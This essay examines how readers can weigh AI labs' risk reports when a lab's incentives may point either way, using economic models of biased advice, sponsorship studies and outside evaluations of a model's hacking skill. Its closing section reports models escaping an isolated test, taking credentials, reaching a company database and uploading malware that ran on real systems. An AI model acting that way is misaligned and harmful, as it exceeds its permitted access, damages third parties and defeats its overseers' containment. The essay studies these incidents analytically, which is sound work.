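Many risk findings are yes-or-no verdicts rather than measurements. A lab might report that a model does or does not have dangerous hacking skills. The usual measure of how strong such a report is as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report gives no evidence either way.

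An unbiased lab that gives the right verdict 80% of the time would report "high" in 80% of cases where the risk is high and in 20% of cases where it is low, so the likelihood ratio for that report is 4. The table compares it with biased labs. The last column is for a reader who thought there was a 50% chance of high risk before the report.

| Lab | Reports "high" when risk is high | Reports "high" when risk is low | Likelihood ratio of "high" | Chance of high risk after a "high" report |
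|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Leans upward | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Leans downward | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Equally likely to lean either way | 67.5% | 32.5% | 2.1 | 67.5% |

A "high" report from a lab that leans downward goes against the lab's interest and has a likelihood ratio of 8, twice that of the same report from an unbiased lab. From a lab that leans upward, a "high" report is weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.6. If the lab is equally likely to lean either way, the ratio is 2.1, well below the average of 1.6 and 8, because most "high" reports come from labs that lean upward. After a "high" report, the chance that this lab leans upward rises from 50% to 77.5%.

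The ratio of 2.1 already accounts for the suspicion that the finding is advertising, so a reader who lowers it again for that reason counts the same suspicion twice.

Fairly small doubts about the direction of a lab's bias remove most of the extra weight that a report against its interest would get. If there is a 10% chance that a lab which seems to lean downward actually leans upward, the likelihood ratio of its "high" report drops from 8 to 4.3. At 25%, the ratio is 2.9, which is lower than for an unbiased lab. A reader therefore needs to be about 90% sure that a lab did not want to give a warning before giving that warning extra weight.

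Reports of defects often pass that test. If OpenAI published research showing that ChatGPT encourages delusions, few people would suspect it of wanting that result. Anthropic's April announcement that a model was dangerously good at finding software flaws fails it, because the company was selling access to the model. A lab that says its product has few defects is reporting what it wanted to find, so the ratio in favour of low risk is about 1.6.

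Someone who only has to guess whether the risk is high will do equally well without knowing the direction of bias. In this example, the best guess is whatever the lab reports, which is right 67.5% of the time whether or not the direction is known. Knowing the direction matters to someone who needs to be confident before acting. Suppose officials will restrict a model only if they are at least 85% sure that it is dangerous. If they know that the lab leans downward, a "high" report will make them 89% sure, and they will receive one in 22.5% of cases. Without knowing the direction, they cannot reach 85% from any single report by that lab.

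### Vague reports and hidden motives

So far we have assumed that the lab's bias is the same whether or not readers know about it. But a lab that knows what its readers suspect may write its report differently. Economists study this with models in which an adviser knows the truth and a decision maker chooses what to do after hearing the advice.

Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, studies an adviser who can be vague but cannot state a falsehood. The adviser discloses a range that must contain the truth, and the reader then chooses a figure. The reader wants that figure to match the truth, while the adviser wants it to be above or below the truth by the amount of its bias.

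Vague reporting doesn't help a lab when the reader knows which finding the lab prefers. Suppose the true risk is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reader knows that the lab wants the figure to look high. If the lab reports "between 50 and 70", the reader settles on 50, because the lab would have ruled out 50 if its evidence allowed. The lab would do better by proving that the risk is at least 60, and the reader would then settle on 60, which is correct. Economists call this unravelling, because each attempt to hide something makes the reader more suspicious until the facts come out. It works even if the reader doesn't know how large the bias is.

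When the direction is unknown, Mezzetti proves that full disclosure can no longer happen in equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. His explanation uses pairs of advisers that he calls twins. Here is one pair:

- The first lab knows that the risk is 50 and wants readers to settle on a figure 10 points higher, which is 60.
- The second knows that the risk is 70 and wants readers to settle on a figure 10 points lower, which is also 60.

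Both labs truthfully report "between 50 and 70", but the true figure is 50 for the first lab and 70 for the second. A reader who cannot tell the labs apart does best by guessing 60, the average of the two. That is the figure both labs wanted the reader to believe, and it is wrong by 10 points every time. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because the least favorable figure is 50 for the first lab and 70 for the second, and the reader doesn't know which lab wrote the report.

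OpenAI's statement in August that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra has a similar form. A lab with fairly weak evidence of danger could use those words to make a model sound impressive, and a lab with strong evidence could use them to sound calm. This does not show that OpenAI was doing either, and it may not have known whether Astra had those abilities.

The twin case needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the adviser always knows the truth and that the reader can verify that the truth lies within the disclosed range. It also assumes that every possible value of the truth is equally likely, with no highest or lowest value, and that upward and downward biases are equally common, equally large and unrelated to the truth. If the scale does have ends, advisers have less room to manipulate near them. For example, a lab that wants its model to look riskier reveals everything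 if the model already has the highest possible risk.

Unequal biases also help the reader. Mezzetti gives formulas for advisers whose bias could be anywhere in a range, and the table applies them to three ranges of the same width.

| Possible biases | Average bias | Advisers who get exactly the figure they want | Reader's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to +8 | 0 | All | 4 |
| −6 to +10 | +2 | Half | 2.25 |
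| 0 to +16 | +8 | None | 0 |

The advisers in the last row are by far the most biased on average, but the reader still learns the truth from them because they are all biased in the same direction. In this model, a tobacco company that could not lie would be a better source than a lab whose motives are uncertain. Real tobacco companies did lie, so the comparison is only a loose one.

Mezzetti suggests that this is why the Bush administration sent Colin Powell, rather than Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld, to present its evidence on Iraqi weapons to the United Nations in 2003. Listeners knew that Cheney and Rumsfeld wanted a war, but they were less sure about Powell. In another of his examples, which is closer to AI, a biotechnology firm may want its scientists to publish early results to attract investors, but may also want them to withhold the results so that competitors cannot copy the work.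 Outsiders then cannot tell what to infer when the firm publishes nothing.

### An experiment with hidden incentives

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a related idea with 80 students at Indiana University. Half played consultants and half played clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was better for the client, and recommended one. The better project was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing. The client could also turn down both and take an alternative worth anything up to $10, in which case the consultant earned nothing.

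Unlike Mezzetti's advisers, these consultants could lie. In one treatment they earned $8 whichever project the client chose, and clients knew this. In another they earned $10 for A and $5 for B, and clients knew that too. In a third, each consultant had an even chance of receiving either pay scheme, and clients did not know which.

Consultants who earned more for A falsely recommended it 41% of the time when clients knew about their pay and 56% of the time when the pay was hidden. Disclosure made a larger difference to the unbiased consultants, who falsely recommended B about 10% of the time when clients knew they were unbiased and 51% of the time when clients could not be sure. Clients were suspicious of recommendations for A, so a consultant with nothing to gain from A in particular could make a sale more easily by recommending B.

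The lying rates can also be used to estimate how reliable reports against interest were. The table gives the resulting chance that a recommendation was correct and how often clients accepted it.

| What clients knew | A correct | B correct | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consultant was unbiased | 89% | 90% | 81% | 76% |
| The consultant earned more for A | 68% | 82% | 45% | 77% |
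| The consultant might be either | 66% | 66% | 52% | 72% |

When clients knew that the consultant preferred A, a recommendation for B went against the consultant's interest and was right 82% of the time. When the incentives were hidden, a recommendation for B was right only 66% of the time, no more often than one for A. The clients did not fully notice this and accepted B 72% of the time, though they would have earned most by accepting it about 66% of the time.

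The evidence is weaker than the sample size of 80 students and hundreds of recommendations suggests. Chung and Harbaugh treated each of the four sessions as a single data point because participants in a session met repeatedly and learned from what happened. Lying increased in all four sessions when the incentives were hidden, for both kinds of consultant. But an increase in all four would occur by chance one time in 16, so the test they thought most suitable could not reach the usual 5% threshold. A second test did, though it relies on an assumption about the data that they considered invalid here.

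Some of the extra lying by biased consultants could also have come from practice, because all the students played the hidden-pay version after the one in which clients knew that consultants preferred A. Practice is a less likely explanation for the lying by unbiased consultants, who had to discover a new way to lie.

The experiment also differs from the situation with frontier labs. One kind of consultant was unbiased and nobody earned more for B, so clients had some idea which way to adjust for bias. Chung and Harbaugh did not test the case a reader of AI risk research may face, in which one lab wants a high finding and another wants a low one.

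### Honest researchers who fear looking biased

The unbiased consultants wanted to make a sale, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that even an adviser who only wants the decision maker to choose well can be tempted to mislead.

His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to deal with racism. A policy maker knows that a racist adviser would also oppose affirmative action, so if the social scientist opposes it, the policy maker will become more suspicious that she is racist and pay less attention to her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

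In his model, the adviser has evidence that is usually right and reports either 0 or 1. An honest adviser shares the decision maker's goals, while a biased one always wants a higher number. Suppose the evidence is right 75% of the time, an honest adviser reports it truthfully, and a biased one always reports 1. Suppose also that the decision maker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest. If the adviser reports 1 and turns out to be wrong, the decision maker lowers that chance to 20%. If the adviser reports 1 and turns out to be right, the decision maker still lowers it, to 43%. If the adviser reports 0, the decision maker raises it to 100%, whether or not the report was correct.

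An honest adviser who cares enough about being heard in future will therefore stop reporting 1 reliably. Morris finds that if the future matters enough compared with the present decision, the decision maker learns nothing from the first round of advice. Suspicion also gives biased advisers a reason to behave better and helps the decision maker identify them. In his model, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harms.

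A safety researcher at a frontier lab could face this pressure from both sides. A finding that the model is very dangerous might look like marketing, and a finding that it poses very little danger might look like an excuse to release it. Morris briefly considers an honest adviser whom people might mistake for someone biased in either direction. The adviser can tell the truth if only two reports are possible, but Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle if there are more.

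That would make moderate findings hard to interpret. A lab could report one because it gains most from a moderate finding, because its researchers are honest but want to avoid suspicion, or because the model really is moderately dangerous.

The pressure should be much weaker where researchers can prove what they found. Morris's result applies to expert judgement that nobody can check. He notes that concern for their reputation would encourage advisers to tell the truth if they could later prove what evidence they had seen. A researcher who publishes the code for a hacking test has less to fear from suspicious readers than one who gives a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

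### When revealing the bias does not help

Mezzetti's model and the Indiana experiment both suggest that labs should have to reveal their incentives, but other economists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Li (2004), in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, studies an adviser who always knows the truth but whose direction of bias is hidden, and finds that revealing the bias never benefits the adviser or the decision maker. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, find that in many cases both sides do better when the adviser does not have to disclose the bias.

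Both papers are about what economists call cheap talk, statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. The standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, shows why openness can backfire in such cases.

Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the reader knows that the adviser wants them to choose a figure 10 points too high. If the reader believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10. Once the reader learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add 20, and so on until exact figures carried no information. Only broad statements would be credible, and with these numbers the most the adviser can credibly say is "below 30" or "above 30". The reader then chooses 15 or 65. When the truth is exactly 30, the adviser wants the reader to choose 40, which is equally far from both, so the adviser gains nothing by lying.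 The reader's error has a standard deviation of 17.6.

Now suppose the adviser is equally likely to want a figure 10 points too high or 10 points too low, and the reader does not know which. The adviser can credibly use at least three statements, which lead the reader to estimate 19, 50 or 81, and the standard deviation of the error falls to 12.5. The reader has no reason to mark the figures down, because the two possible biases cancel out on average, so the adviser has no markdown to overcome and less reason to exaggerate.

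In Mezzetti's model, the reader does best if nearly all advisers lean the same way, whereas Li finds that the reader is better off when the two directions are more evenly balanced. The main difference is whether the reader can check the facts. Suspicion forces advisers to disclose facts that the reader can verify, but otherwise it only makes their words less useful.

Even when an adviser's facts can be verified, a reader can misinterpret silence if the adviser may have no facts to report. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) studies advisers who can stay silent but cannot lie, and who sometimes do not know the truth. A reader who knows that a silent adviser is biased upward will suspect that the truth is low, which is a mistake if the adviser is silent because they do not know it.

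In a version of Li and Liu's model with risks from 0 to 100 and a bias of 10, a reader who does not know the direction of the bias estimates the risk at 50 when the adviser is silent. A reader who knows that the adviser is biased upward estimates it at 48 if the adviser has a 50% chance of knowing the truth, and at 42 if the chance is 80%. An informed adviser hides an equally wide range of bad news whether or not the reader knows the direction, so the reader's extra suspicion does not reduce how much is hidden. Li and Liu conclude that revealing the bias hurts if it is small and the adviser is often ignorant, but helps if the adviser always knows the truth.

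| Source | Can the reader check the advice? | Does the adviser always know the truth? | Effect of revealing the bias on the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzetti | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Li and Liu | Yes | No | Hurts if the bias is small and the adviser is often ignorant, otherwise helps |
| Li | No | Yes | Never helps |
| Li and Madarász | No | Yes | Hurts in many cases |
| Chung and Harbaugh | No | Yes | Helped in the experiment |

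Checking cannot be the whole explanation, because clients in the last row's experiment could not check their advice either. But they were choosing between two projects instead of settling on a number, and they could reject both. The biased consultants had to keep clients from doing that, so they stayed somewhat honest as long as clients knew how the consultants were paid.

Real people may also react to disclosure in ways these models leave out. Chung and Harbaugh contrast their results with a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration.

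The case for revealing a frontier lab's incentives is strongest when outsiders can repeat the test, as anyone who had Amazon's June report could. Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is much harder to check. Telling readers exactly what Anthropic gains from that estimate might only lead them to ignore it.

A lab also cannot solve the problem by announcing its own motives. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds a stage to the cheap talk model in which an adviser describes its bias before learning the truth. With one adviser, the paper finds no equilibrium in which the adviser describes its bias honestly and later gives useful advice, at least if advisers do not choose their statements at random. It does find one when two advisers compete for the same job. Jacob Coxon's assurance that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" has the same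 problem, since someone running a marketing stunt would also say that.

### How much readers discount in practice

Readers trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Respondents read a short description of a finding and rated how much they believed it, then learned about a conflict and rated how much it changed their trust.

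Trust fell by 28% on average. Some respondents had probably expected conflicts from the start, so Barrios and colleagues also compared a conflicted paper with an identical one whose authors have no conflict, and estimated that the conflicted paper is worth 39% less.

The size of a payment made little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million lowered it by 44%. Control over the research mattered more. When a study used a company's private data, trust fell by 20% whatever the study found, and by 27% if the result suited the company. Trust fell by 52% if the company had kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it had given up that right.

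Respondents therefore marked a study down mainly because a company was involved, and only somewhat more because the company would welcome the finding. That approach would work fairly well for research funded by frontier labs, since it is often unclear which finding they prefer. But Barrios and colleagues describe no conflict in which the funder might gain from either finding, so the survey does not show how people react to that situation.

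The percentages are also approximate, because respondents chose from phrases that the researchers then converted into numbers, counting a serious loss of trust as 50% and a moderate one as 20%. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied, but the public sample did not have such a low response rate and showed a larger drop in trust.

Readers' behavior suggests a smaller discount than their statements do. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work*, by Christian Leuz and colleagues, examined citations and recommendations of medical articles. After a change in journal policy made an author disclose a conflict, other researchers cited that author's earlier work less. According to Barrios and colleagues, the study also found that disclosure made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues think this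 understates the discount, because colleagues may not want to offend a powerful author by leaving a paper out.

A reader who distrusts a finding can give it less weight or assume that the truth lies in the opposite direction, and none of these studies separates the two responses. People make the second response when they dismiss a lab's warning as marketing and conclude that the danger must be small. Both responses are reasonable for a drug company's trial, but if a lab is equally likely to lean either way, it is only reasonable to give the finding less weight. If such a lab reports a success rate of 60%, a reader with no other information should still treat 60% as the best single estimate, but be much less sure of it.

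## What can still be predicted, and how to test which way findings lean

Some of a lab's influence on research is predictable even when a reader cannot tell whether the lab would prefer a finding of high or low risk. The lab chooses which questions its staff and grantees study, who may test its models, when results come out and how to describe them. It has these powers whichever result it prefers, because it owns the models and pays for the work. To find out which way the lab leans, researchers have to compare its findings with something else, and studies of drugs and food show several ways to do this.

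### Influence that does not depend on the preferred result

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies affect research on their own products. Most of its examples come from social media, where the company holds the data that outsiders need. The paper assumes that companies dislike evidence of harm, which is doubtful for capability risk. But a lab could use the same methods to favor either kind of finding, since it can leave a reassuring test unpublished as easily as an alarming one.

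A sponsor can influence which questions get studied without asking anyone to cheat. Researchers already differ in their methods and interests, so a company can fund the ones whose approach suits it and then leave them alone. The money helps them publish more, which leads to promotions and editorial posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Their example is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. In social media, Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. That work may be sound, but it directs attention to users' behaviour and away from platform design.

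We should therefore expect research funded by a lab to concentrate on questions useful to the lab. But a neglected question does not prove that a sponsor had influence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, about why so few studies in the field involve human participants. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants.

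Control over access to data can distort findings even if nobody intends it. Researchers in Social Science One, a Meta data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for their data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that this was deliberate, but outsiders had no other data to check Meta's against.

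Access also affected the argument over Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that "you can’t evaluate it yourself". Some outsiders did evaluate it, but according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some results came from an early internal version about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. People who thought Mythos was nothing special may have been right about the version they had in mind.

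A company can also choose when to measure something and when to publish the result. In 2020 Meta worked with academics to study how Facebook affected the US election. During the study it secretly introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. The journal's reviewers did not know about the measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

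Framing includes the choice of statistical threshold. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. The election study used a stricter standard and corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a corrected significance value of 7.6%, and counted this as not significant, though it would have passed the 10% threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but a reader who compared only the headlines would overestimate the evidence for benefits.

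### How much AI research has industry ties

Researchers have measured industry involvement in AI research on a large scale and fairly carefully. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit organisations had funded 51%. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding.

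Bosten and Kleinberg got a higher figure, almost 28%, because they counted authors who work for companies instead of acknowledgements of funding, and they covered a different set of papers. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with outsiders. The share also varied by venue, from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study closer to risk research, in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and societal implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

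None of these figures shows whether industry money makes reported risks higher or lower, because the researchers counted ties, topics and citations but did not record the level of AI risk reported in each paper. They also studied academic papers, whereas frontier labs publish many of their risk findings in model reports on their own websites. Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge that companies such as OpenAI publish mostly through their own channels.

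Recording the level of risk each paper reports would help, but comparing industry papers with all others could still miss a strong effect of sponsorship. If half the sponsors wanted findings of high risk and half wanted findings of low risk, industry papers and the rest could have the same average, as happened with the statin trials. A better design has to separate sponsors by their incentives or compare reports on the same model.

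### Checking a lab's claim against an outside evaluation

The most direct test is for someone outside a lab to measure something the lab has said about a model. In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI examined the two claims separately in June.

The claim about exploiting vulnerabilities held up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so we can be more confident that Mythos beat the trend than about how far it beat GPT-5.5.

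The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools.

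So Anthropic did not exaggerate the jump in exploiting flaws, but it is unclear whether it exaggerated the jump in finding them. This is evidence against the suspicion that the April warning was mostly hype. It covers only one model and one kind of danger, so it can't establish whether Anthropic usually overstates or understates risk.

An outside evaluation is also only as independent as its data. Epoch AI took some of its scores from Anthropic, including results on a test Anthropic built from 405 digital contracts that hackers had exploited. Mythos stood out partly because of a large gain on that test. If Anthropic had inflated those scores, part of the error would have carried over into Epoch AI's index.

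The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem by running its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

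These results broadly support Anthropic's claim, but AISI warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, though Epoch AI records that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Evaluators can disagree without any of them being biased. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. The more tokens an evaluator allowed, the more dangerous the model would probably have appeared. A gap between a lab's figure and an outsider's can be evidence of bias only if both tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and a similar budget.

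A single gap could also be due to chance. Suppose chance makes the gap between the two figures vary by about 10 percentage points from one claim to the next. Researchers would then need about 32 paired claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a lab that overstates risk by 5 points on average, or about 8 if the lab overstates it by 10 points. They should also choose the claims in advance or include all of them, since outsiders are more likely to check claims that sound suspicious.

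The average gap could hide a lab's preference for a moderate finding. In the earlier example, such a lab's report was 0.6 too high when the true level was 2 and 0.8 too low when it was 7, so the average error was almost zero. Researchers would have to check whether the lab overstates small risks and understates large ones.

This check can make an honest lab look as if it is playing down large risks. If researchers sort models by an outside score, some of the models at the top will have scored high by luck, and the lab's own figures for those models will tend to be lower. Researchers who have two outside evaluations of each model can avoid this by using one to sort the models and comparing the other with the lab's figures.

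### The same product under different sponsors

Researchers can study one product and see whether its results change with the sponsor, instead of looking for a neutral measurement. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) did this for antidepressants and antipsychotics, using 509 published trials in which patients and assessors did not know who was taking which drug. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac, another antidepressant, in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker, Wyeth, had funded, but in one of the three trials with other funding.

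Oostrom's method is easiest to follow with paroxetine, another antidepressant. The table gives the share of patients who responded to treatment, which usually meant that their depression score fell by at least half.

| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 |

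The drug's advantage over the placebo was 14 points larger when its manufacturer was involved. Subtracting the placebo result removes anything that raised both groups' scores equally, such as having patients who were likely to recover anyway. Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's involvement made its drug look 49% more effective than it did in the same comparison without the manufacturer.

Timing explains only a little of the sponsorship effect. Companies might sponsor trials at a stage when a drug happens to perform unusually well, and sponsored trials took place about four years earlier than the others. But allowing for the time since approval reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations. The dose, the length of the trial and the severity of patients' illness explained almost none of it.

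Most of the effect seems to come from trials that were never published. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If there were three unpublished trials for every trial in her sample, and they resembled the unpublished trials she had, including them would shrink the effect by about 90%. As she says, this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that honestly reported trials can still be misleading as a group when others go unpublished.

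A similar design could work for AI even if nobody knows how dangerous the models are. In this invented example, two labs each test both labs' newest models on the same hacking tasks and get these success rates.

| Who ran the test | Lab A's model | Lab B's model | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Lab B | 50% | 55% | −5 |

If Lab A finds its own model 10 points more capable than Lab B's, and Lab B finds Lab A's model 5 points less capable than its own, the 15-point disagreement is the combined amount by which the two labs favour their own models. A positive figure means that labs make their own models look more dangerous relative to the competition, as one would expect if hacking skill is good advertising, while a negative figure means that they make them look safer.

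But engineers know how to get the best out of a model they built, which would also produce a positive figure. Having both labs use identical prompts and software would help, though the prompts might still suit one model better. The same comparison could also be run for defects such as bad medical advice. If the engineers' skill explains the figure, each lab should find its own model better at hacking and have no particular reason to find it worse at medicine. A wish to advertise the model would produce much the same pattern, so the identical prompts matter more.

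This test would not detect a lab that exaggerates the danger of every AI model, because the exaggeration would raise both scores by a similar amount. The test is therefore useful for judging claims about particular models, but it cannot settle whether labs overstate the danger of AI in general.

### Sponsors who want opposite results

When Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, a manufacturer's involvement made its drug look 83% more effective. The figure was 39% when she compared against trials with no company involved. The other industry-funded trials often had a sponsor who wanted the opposite result, so the first comparison picks up two biases instead of one.

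Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, compared sponsors with opposing interests in research on artificially sweetened drinks. They collected 31 reviews, published between 1978 and 2014, of how these drinks affect weight. Sweetener companies had funded four of the reviews, and another four had received money from the sugar or water industries, which compete with diet drinks. A conclusion counted as favourable if it did not attribute weight gain to the drinks.

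| Reviews | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|
| Funded by the sweetener industry | 4 of 4 |
| Funded by its competitors | 0 of 4 |
| No disclosed industry funding | 15 of 23 |
| Authors without known ties to the food industry | 1 of 9 |

The last row overlaps with the third because it sorts the reviews by their authors' interests instead of their funding. The abstract originally gave the last row as 4 of 9, a typing error that Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) fixed in *Correction*.

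If funding made no difference, a split as clean as four against none would happen about 3% of the time. That is reasonably good evidence that sponsors mattered, but eight reviews is a very small sample. Mandrioli and colleagues also counted inconclusive reviews as favourable, reasoning that these left open the possibility that the drinks have no effect. A more cautious definition might have reclassified several reviews, especially among the 23. The International Sweeteners Association, which had funded reviews, called the findings "misleading and biased", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Bitter feud* (2016).

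The study is less useful for judging which sponsors strayed further from the truth, because the answer depends on which reviews are used as the neutral baseline. The competitors look like the outliers when compared with the 23 reviews without disclosed industry money, but the sweetener companies do when compared with the nine reviews by authors without known ties. The two baselines differ because many people who wrote supposedly independent reviews had undisclosed ties to the food industry.

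The average of two sponsors' figures is correct only if they are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one sponsor adds 20 points to the true figure and the other subtracts 10, the average will be 5 points too high. The gap between the two figures gives the total amount of bias, but working out each sponsor's share requires a trustworthy third measurement.

To use this test on AI risk, researchers need sponsors with clear and opposed preferences. Defects are the easiest case, because a company sued over its chatbot and the people suing it want opposite findings. For models' hacking skills, researchers might compare a lab that sells restricted access to a powerful model with a developer of open models, which could face new limits if officials took the danger seriously. They would have to write down each sponsor's preference before looking at the findings it funded.

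Sponsors with opposing interests may also study different things. A plaintiff's expert might examine users who came to harm, while the company examines a random sample of all users. Both could report accurate figures that differ by a factor of a hundred because they asked different questions. Choosing the question is still a form of influence, but the two figures would not be competing estimates of the same quantity.

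### One lab before and after its incentives change

A lab's incentives change when it sells shares, when a new law takes effect, or when it starts selling protection against a danger it studies. If the risks it reports change at the same time, the new incentives might be the reason.

Oostrom's study includes a comparison of this kind. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Drug companies still wanted favorable results, but hiding a failed trial became harder, and the effect of sponsorship on published results fell. Oostrom could not isolate the effect of registration, because Congress passed a law on reporting results in 2007 and attitudes to openness were also changing.

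Bosten and Kleinberg suggest, as future work, a version for individual researchers that compares what people publish before and after they join a company. This would hold a person's abilities and interests fairly constant, though someone who moves to a frontier lab may have changed their mind about AI before changing jobs.

Comparing a whole lab's findings over time is difficult because its models change as well. If Anthropic's next model report is more alarming than its last, the model may be more dangerous. Researchers can account for this by tracking the gap between the lab's figures and an outside evaluator's. Suppose a lab reports a 60% success rate on hacking tasks before a share listing, and an outside evaluator measures 55%. After the listing, the lab reports 70% for a new model, and the evaluator measures 75%. The lab's reported figure has risen by 10 points, but the lab has gone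 from overstating the danger by 5 points to understating it by 5.

A second lab whose incentives did not change would make a useful comparison. For Anthropic's listing, that lab might be Google DeepMind, since its parent company's shares were already trading. If the gap changed at both labs, the cause was probably something other than the listing, such as a change in how outsiders run their tests.

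It is too early to apply this test to Anthropic's listing, because by December 5, 2026 its shares had been trading for just over two weeks. It is also unclear when the "before" period ended. Anthropic had filed confidentially by early June, and its managers must have been thinking about investors well before that. Researchers who started the "after" period on the first day of trading would count months of altered incentives as "before". They would do better to leave out the second half of 2026.

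A new rule could allow a cleaner test if it gives only some developers a reason to report less danger. Laws often apply only to developers above a certain size, so researchers could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it. But there are so few frontier labs that each group might contain only two or three companies.

### When a lab reports its own failures

In July 2026 two frontier labs published unflattering accounts of their own models. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the second such disclosure by a major lab that month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during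 internal testing*).

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malware to PyPI, a website where programmers get ready-made Python code. The malware was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

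A report like this deserves extra weight for going against the lab's interest only if the reader can be fairly sure that the lab did not want to publish it. Anthropic could plausibly have wanted to publish it to be candid, to advertise, or because it expected the story to come out anyway.

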